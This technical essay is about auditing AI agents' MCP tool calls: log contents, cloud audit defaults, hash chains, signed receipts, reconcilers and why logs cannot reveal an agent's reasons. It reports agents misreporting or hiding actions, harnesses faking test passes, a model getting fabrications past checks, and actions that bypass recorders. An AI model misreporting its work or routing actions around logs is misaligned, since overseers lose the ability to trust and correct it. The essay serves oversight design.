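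So far dos Reis and Dravid have published results only for the simulated microscope. All 120 tests that didn't involve a language model passed. When a small model was in control, 12 to 15 of 15 further tests passed, depending on the run, and the failures came from the model doing steps in the wrong order. The security design is minimal. The program that forwards commands to a real microscope would accept them from any software on the same computer, so another program could move the stage without the MCP server logging it. Dos Reis and Dravid say that commercial platforms offer more detailed audit trails.

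### What a simulation record needs

An auditor can check a simulation by running it again, but the check is fair only if the second run repeats the first. That requires a record of at least the solver version, the input files, the random seed, the units and the convergence status. Of these, the `tools/call` message for bracket 17 includes only the units, which appear in the names `cooling_rate_c_per_min` and `peak_stress_mpa`.

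Logs have to include version numbers for the libraries as well as the solver. The simulated microscope in NUANCE-MCP gives identical numbers on different computers, but only with a fixed version of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work.

Input files are harder to keep because there are so many. The SPECFEM earthquake simulator that Ren and colleagues connected to MCP reads its settings from files with standard names such as `Par_file` and `STATIONS`, and it may use a mesh from another program. Because the file names stay the same from run to run while the contents change, a log that stores only the names records almost nothing useful about the inputs. The server has to save a copy of each file, since a hash alone would show that a file had changed but not what it used to contain.

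A chemistry project has examples of the other fields. In *Geometry Sets the Neutral MLIP-DFT Gap in Non-Covalent Binding*, Ding, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods of calculating how strongly two molecules bind, using 5,567 pairs of molecules. They ran one of the methods, a fast machine-learning approximation called RAPIDS, through an MCP tool. RAPIDS places the two molecules in various positions and keeps the best result. Some of those positions are random, so a rerun without the original seed may try different ones and return a different result.

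Units matter in the same project because RAPIDS checks energies in electronvolts, while the published results are in kilocalories per mole. One electronvolt is about 23 kilocalories per mole. A stored energy of 2.2 with no unit could be a typical small error, if it is in kilocalories per mole, or the threshold at which RAPIDS treats a result as a catastrophic failure, if it is in electronvolts.

Convergence status shows whether the solver reached a stable answer. For every pair and method, Ding and colleagues stored the binding energy, the time taken and a status flag. Most of the missing results came from calculations that didn't converge. An MCP server's author has to decide how to report these calculations. If the server returns the solver's last number with `isError` set to `false`, the log will show a normal result.

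The route a call takes can also affect what runs. Ding and colleagues sent all their RAPIDS benchmark runs through the MCP tool so that one of the tool's consistency checks would be active throughout. A log entry that names RAPIDS but not the route would leave an auditor unsure whether that check ran.

A complete record lets an auditor repeat a calculation, but the rerun would give the same result even if that result is wrong. RAPIDS was off by an average of 1.37 kilocalories per mole for uncharged pairs, but its average error was between 8.5 and 22.9 kilocalories per mole on three sets of charged molecules.

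### What a database record needs

A database changes all the time, so running a query again may give a different answer for perfectly innocent reasons. The record has to preserve what happened at the time:

- The statement that the database executed, with its actual values filled in.
- The transaction ID, the database's own number for a group of changes that succeed or fail together. It leads to the database's log, where an auditor can check whether the change became permanent or the database reversed it.
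- The number of rows affected. An update meant for one bracket may have changed 40,000 rows because someone left out a condition.
- The values before and after. Suppose the results table already held a cooling rate of 8 for bracket 17 and the agent overwrote it with 5. The statement contains the 5, but the 8 is gone unless someone saved it.

The log also needs to store the results of queries that only read data, or at least a way to recover the table as it was when the query ran. The result can depend on the date even if nobody changes the table. In a film-rental database, for instance, a rental becomes overdue as time passes. An agent that told a customer on Monday that nothing was overdue may have been right, even though the same query finds two late films on Friday.

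Instruments need some of both kinds of record. A specimen that the beam has damaged can't go through the same measurement again, so the log should include the specimen's identity, the instrument's calibration at the time and the position the stage actually reached, which may differ from the one the agent requested.

### How a tool's design shapes its log

A server's developer decides much of what a log will reveal when choosing which tools to offer. The results database for the bracket could have a general tool that accepts any statement in SQL, the standard database language, or a named tool for one operation. The agent's request would then take one of these forms:

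```json
{"name": "run_sql",
 "arguments": {"query": "INSERT INTO results (part_id, rate) VALUES ('bracket-17', 5)"}}

{"name": "save_result",
 "arguments": {"part_id": "bracket-17", "cooling_rate_c_per_min": 5, "run_id": "sim-0412"}}
```

The `save_result` entry is easy to read, and a program can search a year's log for every saved result. It also contains the simulation's run ID, because the developer could require that argument. With `run_sql`, the model wrote a valid SQL statement that omitted the run ID, so the link to the simulation is lost.

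But `run_sql` has one advantage over a named tool such as `save_result`, because its log contains the exact SQL statement. The statement that `save_result` runs is in the server's code, so if a developer changed that code, calls made before and after the change would look the same in the log. The log of a named tool should therefore record the version of the tool's code with each call.

*From SQL Generation to Tool Selection* (Bogliolo, 2026) compared named tools with a general SQL tool, mainly for accuracy, using four small models and seventeen tasks on a film-rental database. The models scored 0.939 out of 1 with five named tools and 0.666 with the SQL tool, but Bogliolo had developed the tools and the scoring on the same tasks, which favours the named tools. A third set of tools, which only looked up records in the tables, scored lowest at 0.605, so naming tools isn't enough by itself.

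The scoring method is more useful for an audit than the scores. Bogliolo's program could check whether a model had called the right named tools in the right order with valid arguments, but for the SQL tool it could check only the final answer. An auditor would also find the SQL calls harder to check. Checking a rule such as "every saved result must cite a simulation below 120 megapascals" takes a few lines of code if the log contains `save_result`, but with `run_sql` someone first has to work out which statements save results.

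In Bogliolo's test, models writing their own SQL often got the meaning of "overdue" wrong. They looked for films without a return date but did not check whether the rental period had ended. Such a query runs without error, and a reader of the log would notice the mistake only if they knew the shop's rule. With a named tool, a person writes that rule once and others can review it.

General tools are common in practice. In *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of 28.5 million tool calls by coding agents on GitHub, 37.4% of the calls were shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Writing a named tool for every possible shell command would be impractical, and a coding agent probably needs the freedom. For a database with a few routine operations, however, the developer can offer a named tool for each and require approval for anything else.

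### The logs that AWS and Google Cloud keep

Cloud providers have the most widely available records of MCP calls. Amazon Web Services (AWS) logs calls to its main MCP server in CloudTrail, its service for recording activity in customers' accounts. An entry contains the caller's identity and IP address, the time, an exact copy of the request's parameters, the response, the server's version and the running time in milliseconds. These details cover much of the first three audit questions, which are who asked, what the agent requested and what ran.

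CloudTrail files don't keep events in order, so an auditor has to sort them by time. Tool names may also differ from those in the host's transcript because AWS drops a prefix. For example, a tool that appears to the model as `aws___retrieve_skill` is logged as `retrieve_skill`. AWS documents log entries only for tools that require a login.

The default settings are a more serious problem. AWS labels its example entry for this server as a data event. CloudTrail delivers events to long-term storage through trails, which leave out data events unless the customer selects them and pays extra, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. A company could easily assume that it has a full record of its agents' calls and find out only after an incident that it never turned on this logging.

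Another AWS server handles data-processing jobs in SageMaker Unified Studio. Its example log entry is a management event, which trails record by default, but AWS replaces the arguments and results with three asterisks. An auditor can learn that an agent called `generate_spark_upgrade_plan` and that the call succeeded, but not what the agent asked for. Masking protects customers' private data and does little harm when the tool's name is specific, but for a general tool like `run_sql` it would hide almost everything about what the agent did.

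Google Cloud divides its MCP audit logs by the permission each call needs. Calls that change administrative settings go to the Admin Activity log. Calls that read data, write data or read settings go to the Data Access log, which is off by default because it can grow very large. An agent could therefore change the contents of a table without leaving an entry in the MCP audit log unless someone has turned on the Data Access log.

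The customer may still find traces elsewhere. BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large datasets, has an MCP tool that can run any statement, including deletions. According to Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, every query sent through this tool gets the label `goog-mcp-server: true`, so an auditor can distinguish it from queries sent in other ways.

AWS adds similar marks to requests that pass through the MCP servers it manages. The service that carries out the request can then apply different rules to agents, such as letting them read stored files but not delete them. An AWS workshop shows customers how to find the marks in that service's own log entries.

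These marks show which route a request took, but not whether an agent made it. A developer's agent can also run AWS's ordinary command-line program in a shell, and its requests then look just like the developer's own. Many of the calls in *AgentLogs* went through a shell, so such requests could make up a large share of what agents do in some accounts.

Google Cloud's *Use the BigQuery MCP server* directs developers who want a custom tool for a fixed query to a version of the server that runs on their own machine. Google's documentation on MCP audit logs covers its remote servers, so a developer who switches to get clearer tool names in the log may have to build that log themselves.

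### Joining the records of one job

No single log contains the whole bracket job. If the operators kept good records, the material would be spread over five places:

| Record | What it holds | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Host transcript | The engineer's name and instruction, the tool descriptions, the model's written reasoning, three calls | Trace `7c1e`, run `sim-0412` |
| Simulation server's log | Two calls with arguments and results | Trace `7c1e`, run `sim-0412`, solver job 88121 |
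| Solver's records | Version, mesh, input files, convergence | Solver job 88121 |
| Database server's log | One call to `save_result` | Trace `7c1e`, run `sim-0412`, transaction 550731 |
| Database's log | The new row and its values | Transaction 550731 |

Suppose the bracket cracks. The investigator looks up the part number in the results database and finds a row with a cooling rate of 5 and the run ID `sim-0412`. The simulation server's log lists the solver job for that run, 88121, and the solver's records show that the job used a coarse mesh, which made the predicted stress too low. The investigator can also trace the row back to the engineer's instruction by following the transaction ID to the database server's log, and the trace ID there to the host's transcript.

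Each step depends on a programmer having stored two identifiers together. If the MCP server's log lacks the database's transaction ID, the investigator has to match entries by their times and values, which can cause mismatches when clocks are out of sync or a client has sent the same request twice. The database's own log may not show who made a request either, because many servers connect through one shared account and every entry then appears to come from the server.

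AWS's documentation gives an example of two log entries that can be matched. While the SageMaker server carries out a tool call, it starts a job on another AWS service, which makes its own log entry. That entry names the MCP server that sent the request, and its shared event ID matches the request ID of the original tool call. It also has fields for the steps of the job, so it can supply some of the detail that the MCP server's entry masks.

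When a query to BigQuery takes longer than 20 seconds (the default threshold), the server returns a job ID, which the agent uses to collect the result. According to Google Cloud's *MCP Reference*, a fast query may return no job ID. Calls that finish quickly, probably the majority, may therefore be the hardest to match with BigQuery's records.

Two logs can have different numbers of entries even if nobody has removed any. One call to a SPECFEM server may start several programs. The film-rental server in Bogliolo's study can answer a repeated question from a stored copy, so its log would show a call with no matching query in the database. An auditor has to know how each server works before treating a difference as suspicious.

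PROV-AGENT avoids much of this trouble by sending everything to one database from the start. Oak Ridge could arrange that because it ran the printer, the simulations and the agent's tools. When three companies run the host, the server and the backend, they have to agree on the identifiers beforehand and keep their logs for similar periods. If the solver's operator deletes job records after 30 days, an investigator who looks later will have the number 88121 but no job record to match it.

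### How many servers keep usable logs?

No one seems to have published a count of the deployed MCP servers that keep usable logs. The nearest measurement is of host applications. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) examined 1,723 open-source hosts on GitHub and found that 90.8% had logging switched on by default. They used a language model to classify the code and checked its labels against 50 applications they had classified by hand. The labels were correct 98.3% of the time across all the features they studied.

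In the 90.8%, Majeed and colleagues included any application that logged at least part of its dealings with servers, so a program that only writes a line when it connects would count. Their definition doesn't require the log to contain arguments or results, or to be kept after the program closes. They also found that only 37.2% of applications ask the user before running a tool. In 16.4%, logging was the only form of oversight, so the quality of those logs is important.

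Servers are much harder to survey. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) sampled 179 remote servers from two public registries and found that 82.9% of those it could reach were closed to automated security analysis. Login requirements make servers safer but also keep researchers out. Even open servers don't normally show their logs to visitors, so a proper count would need the operators' cooperation.

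For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly sampled 400 servers that run on a user's own machine. Only 195 started and responded, offering 2,766 tools in total. None of the tools had a serious error in the schema that the protocol requires, but 58.8% lacked the optional safety annotations, such as a label for tools that only read data. Afsar didn't study logging, but developers who skip optional labels this often are probably not much more diligent about optional trace identifiers or a recommendation to keep logs.

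Large collections of real logs also have gaps. The sessions in *AgentLogs* come from a major platform with a standard format, and those with a log average about 46 tool calls each. Yet 25.3% of all sessions have no record of which model ran, so an investigator who wanted to repeat the agent's decision in one of those sessions wouldn't know which model to use.

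## Tests of whether a record is complete and unaltered

A missing log entry is harder to notice than a blank field because it leaves no visible gap. Anyone who opens one of the *AgentLogs* sessions that lack a model name can see that the name is missing. But if the failed simulation at 10 °C per minute had never reached the log for bracket 17, the other two entries would still look like a complete and orderly job.

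A log is complete if every action has an entry, and it has integrity if nobody has changed the entries since the recorder wrote them. Integrity is much easier to prove, and people often present a signed log as if it proved both.

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical log that passes a test for alteration but may still be incomplete. A firm's agent keeps a signed log of its emails. Every signature is valid, and the log lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses. The firm's mail gateway, which the agent doesn't control, recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account, and the valid signatures are consistent with all three explanations.

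Zhao and colleagues also prove a general version. Suppose the firm claims that a person approved every email, and the only records come from the agent and the team that runs it, who may leave things out. Even if every email in the records has an approval, the agent could have sent another without approval and omitted it. The records would be identical either way, so no method of reading them can establish that the claim is true. A single authenticated email is enough to disprove the claim if an independent and complete list of approvals has nothing that covers it.

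### Three recorders and a reconciler

An agent's own summary of its work is a poor substitute for a log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) covers 5,115 sessions in which an agent wrote a report at the end, and found that the reports mentioned on average 9.4% of the actions. This is mostly because summaries are meant to condense, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. But because they leave out so much, an auditor needs an account of each step, preferably from something other than the agent.

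Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe such a design from Oracle, for agents that investigate faults in cloud services. The agent writes a structured entry for each step, with the tool calls and its stated reasons for them. Three recorders outside the agent's control collect separate evidence:

- The MCP recorder is a wrapper around each server program that communicates over standard input and output. It passes every message through unchanged and saves a copy.
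- The shell recorder logs each command, with its arguments and the time, before the command runs.
- The file recorder notes every file that the agent creates, changes or deletes in its working directories.

The agent can read these logs but can't modify them. After the session, a program called the reconciler compares the logged calls with the steps the agent recorded. A logged call with no matching step is a hidden action, and a step with no matching call is a fabricated one. When a call and a step match, the reconciler also compares their tool names and inputs.

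Vispute and Kadam describe an error from their own deployment that shows why comparing inputs matters. An agent reported searching the Montreal region, but its call named Ashburn. Counting calls wouldn't reveal the error, because the one reported step matched one call to the right tool. An engineer who read only the agent's account would have treated Montreal as already checked. The recorders show that the account is wrong, but not why the agent sent the wrong region.

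The reconciler summarises its findings in a fidelity score between 0 and 1. Vispute and Kadam list five parts of the score but give no formula for combining them: coverage of MCP calls, coverage of shell commands, and the rates of matching tool names, fabricated calls and hidden calls. No separate part covers mismatched inputs, so an agent that made twenty calls and misreported the region in one could apparently get full marks on all five.

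Even a score from a better formula would hide how serious each mismatch is. One hidden command that deletes a table is far worse than fifty that list the contents of a folder, so an auditor should read the mismatches themselves. There is also no evidence yet of what a typical score looks like, because Vispute and Kadam had only planned the measurements when they published the design in March 2026.

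### Actions that never pass through MCP

The shell and file recorders are there because an MCP recorder captures only messages between a client and an MCP server. Many hosts have built-in tools for running commands and editing files, which don't need a server. If the bracket agent had access to a shell, it could add its row to the results database with the database's command-line program. The row would appear in the table, but the MCP log would contain no `save_result` call. The agent might do this without intending to hide anything, just because it was quicker.

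*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three widely used coding agents and found that permission checks were attached to individual tools instead of covering everything the agent's process did. A rule attached to one tool therefore doesn't apply to the others, and a recorder attached to one tool doesn't capture what the others do.

A recorder in the operating system can cover more, since every program must use the operating system to open a file or a network connection. *AgentSight* (2025) takes this approach, which works with any agent framework. But a busy computer produces an enormous number of these events, and someone has to pick out the agent's and work out what they were for. Where an MCP log shows that the agent saved a cooling rate of 5 for bracket 17, the operating system's record may show only a few hundred encrypted bytes going to a database.

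None of these recorders can capture what a remote server does with a request, so the auditor still depends on the server's operator for that information.

### How well a second record works

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a second record helps. It studies harnesses, the programs that run a model and carry out its requests. In MCP, the host does this job. A language model first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. A model from another vendor reached the same conclusion.

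Testing also revealed a gap that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one in a reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejected replies were missing from the records of 19 of the 28 runs in one set of tests, though every record looked orderly. The rejected calls never ran, so a list of executed actions could still be complete, but an auditor would not see everything the model had tried to do.

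Dai and colleagues found the gap because they kept a ledger outside the harness. It logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, as well as the processes that started and the files that changed. A program compared the ledger with the harness's record in both directions, much like Oracle's reconciler. For the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the rules before making any records. The program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It did flag 15 of the unaltered records, but only because SWE-agent's calls were missing from them.

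Careful reading is a poor alternative for detecting alterations. On an earlier set of 115 altered records, the best-performing of three AI models detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

In the hardest case, the harness misled the model too. Dai and colleagues had the harness change the output of a failing software test to a pass before either the model or the record received it. The log of model traffic then contained the same false line as the record, so comparing the two revealed nothing. The other half of the ledger had stored the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded, and this exposed the false result in all 11 runs in which a test had failed. In the bracket example, the equivalent would be checking the host's transcript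 against the solver's own records instead of against the messages.

A second record has its own weak points. Dai and colleagues' design requires that the harness be unable to alter the ledger or bypass it to reach the model. The researchers also gave a model the checking rules and asked it to get fabrications past them. It succeeded in 35 of 100 attempts against the original rules, all through one gap. A one-line repair made after the first 50 attempts caught all of the next 50. The ledger's operator could also rewrite it. To check for this, Dai and colleagues compared 708 calls with the model provider's stored copies, and all of them matched. The tests covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so nobody knows how well the comparison would work on a job that runs for days.

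### What a hash chain exposes

Once a recorder has written an entry, a hash chain can reveal later changes to it. A hash function, H, gives each entry a fingerprint that depends on the entry itself and on the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is the entry at position i, h_i is the hash stored with it, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. To check the log, a program starts from h_0, recalculates each hash and compares it with the stored one. The program in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) does this and reports the position of the first mismatch.

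A toy version makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Let each entry for bracket 17 be just its cooling rate, so that the two simulations and the saved result are 10, 5 and 5. Let H multiply the previous hash by 31, add 17 times the entry and keep the last three digits, and let h_0 be 1. Then:

- h_1 = 31 × 1 + 17 × 10 = 201
- h_2 = 31 × 201 + 17 × 5 = 6316, which becomes 316
- h_3 = 31 × 316 + 17 × 5 = 9881, which becomes 881

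The table shows what happens to this chain in different circumstances:

| What happened | Entries | Stored hashes | Does the chain verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10, 5, 5 | 201, 316, 881 | Yes |
| Someone changed the 10 to a 7 | 7, 5, 5 | 201, 316, 881 | No, the first hash should be 150 |
| Someone deleted the middle entry | 10, 5 | 201, 881 | No, the second hash should be 316 |
| Someone deleted the last entry | 10, 5 | 201, 316 | Yes |
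| Someone changed the 10 to a 7 and recalculated every hash | 7, 5, 5 | 150, 735, 870 | Yes |
| The recorder wrote 7 in the first place | 7, 5, 5 | 150, 735, 870 | Yes |
| The recorder never logged the first simulation | 5, 5 | 116, 681 | Yes |

Real systems apply a function such as SHA-256 to the whole entry. The toy example has only a thousand possible hashes, so a forger could quickly find a different entry with the same hash, which isn't practical with SHA-256. But using a stronger function would not change the last column of the table.

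If someone outside the operator's control had kept a copy of the final hash, 881, they would notice two of the undetected changes, the deletion of the last entry and the recalculated chain. Such a copy is called a checkpoint, and it protects only the entries that existed when it was made. Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, an authorization and audit tool for coding agents, tested this on a log of 600 entries with a checkpoint at entry 400. The checkpoint revealed that the log had been cut to 350 entries, but not that it had been cut to 550.

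A checkpoint can't help with the last two rows of the table. If the recorder wrote 7 from the start, the outside party would keep the hash of a false log. Dai and colleagues confirmed this with aider, another coding agent. They gave it a hash chain, then made it omit the model's reply from 14 records and add an invented sentence to 14 others as it wrote them. The chain correctly verified on all 28, because nobody had changed those records after they were written.

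### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine a hash chain with a detailed format for each entry and a public checkpoint. Every event has eight fields, which for the bracket's second simulation might hold the following:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed |
| Policy evaluation | The rule that limits solver runs, its version and its verdict |
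| Human approval | The engineer's identity, the question on the screen and the time of the answer |
| Execution | The command that went to the solver |
| Effects | A peak stress of 96 megapascals |
| Context provenance | Hashes of any documents the agent retrieved, the earlier result it drew on, and whether this was a test or production system |
| Code provenance | Hashes that identify the versions of the agent and its tools |
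| Delegation provenance | Any other agent that requested the work, and the authority it passed on |

These fields cover much more than an MCP message does and would fill several of the gaps in the bracket's log. However, the name "intent" overstates what the first field contains, because the recorder deliberately leaves out the model's written reasoning. The field would show a proposed rate of 5 with no explanation for it.

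The recorder adds each event to a hash chain and groups the events into batches of, for example, 100. It combines the hashes in each batch pair by pair until one remains, forming a Merkle tree. With this final hash, an auditor can confirm that an event belongs to a batch of 100 by checking about seven other hashes instead of all the events. The recorder links the batch to the previous one and publishes the resulting 32-byte value on a public blockchain, where the operator can't alter it. This method, called external anchoring, works like the copied checkpoint, except that the two sides of a dispute don't need to agree beforehand on who keeps the copy.

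Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the recorder by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone caught every reordering and nine of ten edits and deletions, missing only changes to the last event. Adding batching caught those too. The researchers also tested forks, in which the operator keeps two versions of the log and shows each to a different person. All ten forks went unnoticed until the researchers compared the versions with the anchored values, which exposed every fork. There were no false alarms.

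These perfect scores follow almost directly from how hashes work, so the test mainly shows that the program has no obvious bugs. Bindschaedler and colleagues also note that if an attacker takes over the machine and cuts the log short, detecting the cut requires a copy kept elsewhere.

The measurements of overhead are more informative. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and 512 bytes instead of 272. About one event in a hundred closed a batch and took roughly 30 milliseconds. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Smaller batches cost more but leave fewer recent events unprotected. At one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds of history that an attacker could still rewrite. The events were mostly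 synthetic, with only 38 from real coding runs, but *AuditWeave* (2026) also found low overhead, recording about 44,600 chained events per second on one processor core. A simulation takes seconds or hours, so the delay a hash chain adds is too small to justify leaving it out.

Most companies probably don't need the blockchain either. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain on storage that prevents overwriting is enough for an internal audit. They also state explicitly that completeness is not a goal. An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace in the chain, the batch or the anchor. They suggest that special hardware could one day prove that an unmodified recorder was handling the agent's calls, but that proof still wouldn't cover actions taken by another route.

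### Receipts signed by the server

The integrity methods described so far protect a record that the operator's own software writes. A digital signature can add evidence from another party, if that party holds the signing key. The signer uses a private key to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the message came from that signer and hasn't changed. MCP has no built-in way to authenticate requests or replies, as *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) points out, so signed receipts have to be added separately.

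In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the program that runs the agent signs a receipt for each call. If the model reports that a search returned five results but the receipt records three, the mismatch is obvious. This works well against a model that makes things up, but offers no protection against a dishonest operator, who controls the program and its key. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) states a similar limit of its own design, which assumes that the running program and the logger are trustworthy during execution.

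*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a protocol called Sello, in which the server holds the key instead. After carrying out a call, the server writes a receipt with the time, the outcome and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it and sends it to a public log that accepts additions but not changes. If the simulation server had done this for bracket 17, the company running the host couldn't have later altered the cooling rate or invented a run without the forgery being detectable. Each receipt is 467 bytes and adds about 0.45 milliseconds of computing per call, plus the time to reach the public log.

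The auditor still has to trust several parties:

- The server may sign something false. If it returned yesterday's stored answer instead of running the solver, the signature on that answer would be perfectly valid. It could also collude with the operator.
- Someone must keep an accurate list of which key belongs to which server, and a thief who steals a key can sign receipts until its owner cancels it.
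- The public log may return ten receipts when it holds twenty. Each of the ten would pass every check.

A server can also easily lose its independence in MCP, because it can run on the user's own machine. The operator then controls both the host and the server, so the server's signature is little better as evidence than the host's. Even when the server is honest and independent, a missing receipt doesn't show whether the agent did nothing or acted through another route.

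A validly signed record can also be inconsistent. Zhou's tool logs its decision to allow or refuse an action and later signs a receipt that copies the details. The checking program originally did not compare some of the copied details with the log entry, and Zhou produced five validly signed receipts that passed despite contradicting their own evidence. Adding the comparisons fixed this. Even a consistent receipt from this tool shows only that the agent had permission to act, not that the action ran.

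For now, these questions are mostly about a design, because Figuera reported that Sello had no adoption in May 2026. A server's operator would take on the extra work of signing, but other people's auditors would get most of the benefit.

### Full content or hashes

Every recorder must keep either the data itself or only a hash of it. The full text is far more useful to an investigator but far more dangerous if it leaks. *Epistemic Guard* (2026), which signs a receipt for each MCP call as it passes through a proxy, stores the arguments in full and the output as a hash. For the bracket, its receipts would show the rates of 10 and 5 but not the stresses of 148 and 96 megapascals. An auditor could not recover the stresses from the hashes, but could use the hashes to confirm results obtained from the solver's own records.

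Hashing also doesn't hide a value that has few possibilities. If the value can only be a whole number from 1 to 20, anyone can hash all twenty and see which one matches. Mixing in a long random secret before hashing prevents this, but then someone has to keep the secret for the auditor. Even when the content is encrypted, Sello's public log reveals which server signed each receipt and which receipts share an access token, and a competitor might learn something from that.

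Investigators need some private details that a hash would hide. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) introduces a research tool that saves everything, including the full context before each model call and the notes an agent has stored about its user. In 3,000 trials with fixed search results, short notes about a user changed which news sources the models cited when answering questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. A note that the user was a Republican shifted the citations to the right. A hash of that note would let an auditor verify a copy of it but would not reveal that the agent had been given the user's politics.

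The most practical compromise is to encrypt the full content, store it separately from the log, and put only its hash in the chain. The Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt each event with a separate key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't read the rest. This restriction depends on the operator's cooperation, because a court that obtained a batch's key could read every event in it.

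The same separation lets an operator delete personal data without breaking the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) erases the encrypted content after a set period and leaves the hashes in place, so the log still verifies. If the bracket's operator did this after six months and the bracket cracked after two years, an investigator could prove that the agent had called `run_thermal_sim` twice and `save_result` once, and that nobody had altered those entries, but the log would no longer contain the cooling rates.

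## The argument that a tool-call log cannot identify the reason for a call

If every record of bracket 17 survived, complete and unaltered, an auditor could prove that the agent simulated a cooling rate of 10, then 5, and saved the 5, but would still not know why it chose 5 and not 7. Vispute and Kadam, who designed the three recorders and the reconciler at Oracle, argue that this gap exists because different reasons can leave the same record, not because the logging is careless. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability, meaning that two explanations predict the same data, so no one can tell from the data which is correct.

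### The proposition and its three grounds

Vispute and Kadam compare two kinds of record. One of them, computational state, is what agent software saves after each step so that it can resume after a crash: the message history, the software's own stored values, and the tool calls with their arguments and results. It already contains more than a tool-call log, because the message history includes everything the model wrote.

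Reasoning provenance is a structured record of why the agent took each step. Vispute and Kadam's example is an agent that investigates a database nobody can connect to. In its second step, the agent checks the listeners, the programs that accept connections on each machine:

| Field | What it holds | Entry for the listener check |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Why the agent chose the action | Find the machine that is failing |
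| Observation | What it concluded from the result | The listener on node 3 is down, which explains the failures |
| Inference | How the conclusion changed its strategy | Immediate cause found, so look for the root cause on node 3 |
| Plan version | Which plan the step belonged to | Version 1 |

Their proposition is that nobody can, in general, faithfully rebuild the reasoning provenance from the computational state in a standard form that allows comparison between runs. Someone has to capture it while the agent works. They give three grounds:

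- One call fits many intents. An agent might check the listeners because it is working through every layer of the system in order, or because it found the code "TNS" in an error message. The call is the same in both cases.
- One result fits many readings. The tool returned "Node1: OK, Node2: OK, Node3: TNS-12541 no listener". The record preserves that text, but the conclusion that node 3 explains the customers' complaints is the agent's interpretation.
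- Stated inferences vary from run to run. A model may write out its change of plan at length, in half a sentence or not at all, depending on the model, the prompt and chance.

Vispute and Kadam claim that reasons extracted from saved state would be too unreliable and too uneven to compare across a thousand investigations. They support this with the worked incident, not with measurements. They don't claim that extraction is logically impossible, since a model's response may contain a plain statement of intent that a person or a program can read.

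The three grounds aren't equally strong. Better text-reading software could reduce the problem of varied wording and, to some extent, the ambiguity of results. Intent is harder to recover because it may not be in the text at all. The structured entry that Vispute and Kadam have the agent write at each step fixes the format, but they acknowledge that the agent may still give a tidy story that doesn't match how it reached the decision. They suggest checking whether agents that report ruling out a network fault actually ran network checks. That would expose a stated intent that contradicts the action, but it couldn't show which explanation of the listener check is right, because both fit the action.

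### The same argument in probabilities

The core of the argument doesn't depend on formats. Suppose the database server also has a lookup tool, and before its second simulation the agent found a row showing that the factory had cooled bracket 16 at 5 °C per minute. The auditor now has two candidate reasons for the call at 5:

- Reason A: the agent followed the row for bracket 16.
- Reason B: the agent followed the remark in the tool's description, "typical cooling rate: 5 °C per minute".

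The numbers that follow are invented to show the arithmetic. The auditor starts with A and B at 50% each and assumes that exactly one is right. Either reason would produce the logged call 90% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of those two probabilities:

odds of A to B = (0.5 / 0.5) × (0.9 / 0.9) = 1

The log does not change the odds, and neither would a thousand more logs of the same job with the same row and the same remark, because each one multiplies the odds by 1.

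Now someone reruns the agent from just before the call, with the row for bracket 16 changed from 5 to 8. If A is right, the agent should usually abandon 5, so A predicts the same call only 20% of the time. B still predicts it 90% of the time. The agent requests 5 again:

odds of A to B = 1 × (0.2 / 0.9) ≈ 0.22

The probability of A drops from 50% to about 18%. A second rerun with the same outcome would lower it to about 5%. If the first rerun had produced a different rate, the odds would have been 0.8 to 0.1 in favor of A, and its probability would have risen to about 89%.

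The auditor can only weigh reasons that someone has thought of. The model may have halved the failed rate of 10 out of a habit from training, which needs neither the row nor the remark. Suppose this reason, C, also predicts 5 in 90% of runs. If all three reasons start at one third, the first rerun leaves A at 10% and B and C at 45% each. To separate B from C, the auditor would need another rerun, this time without the remark.

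### Exposure and influence

The row and the remark were both in the model's context when it wrote the call, so the model was exposed to both. A good log can establish that exposure without establishing whether either one influenced the call, that is, made a difference to it.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, distinguishes between using an item and depending on it. A step "uses" an item if the software supplied it, so a step that receives ten search results uses all ten, even if none of them mattered. A step "depends on" an item only if it would have behaved differently without it. Software can log use directly, but showing dependence normally requires removing or changing the item and running the step again, or a similar test.

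Wang and colleagues also distinguish what influences a choice from what justifies it. The row for bracket 16 might have led the agent to choose 5 even if bracket 16 was half as thick as bracket 17 and its cooling rate was no guide to bracket 17's.

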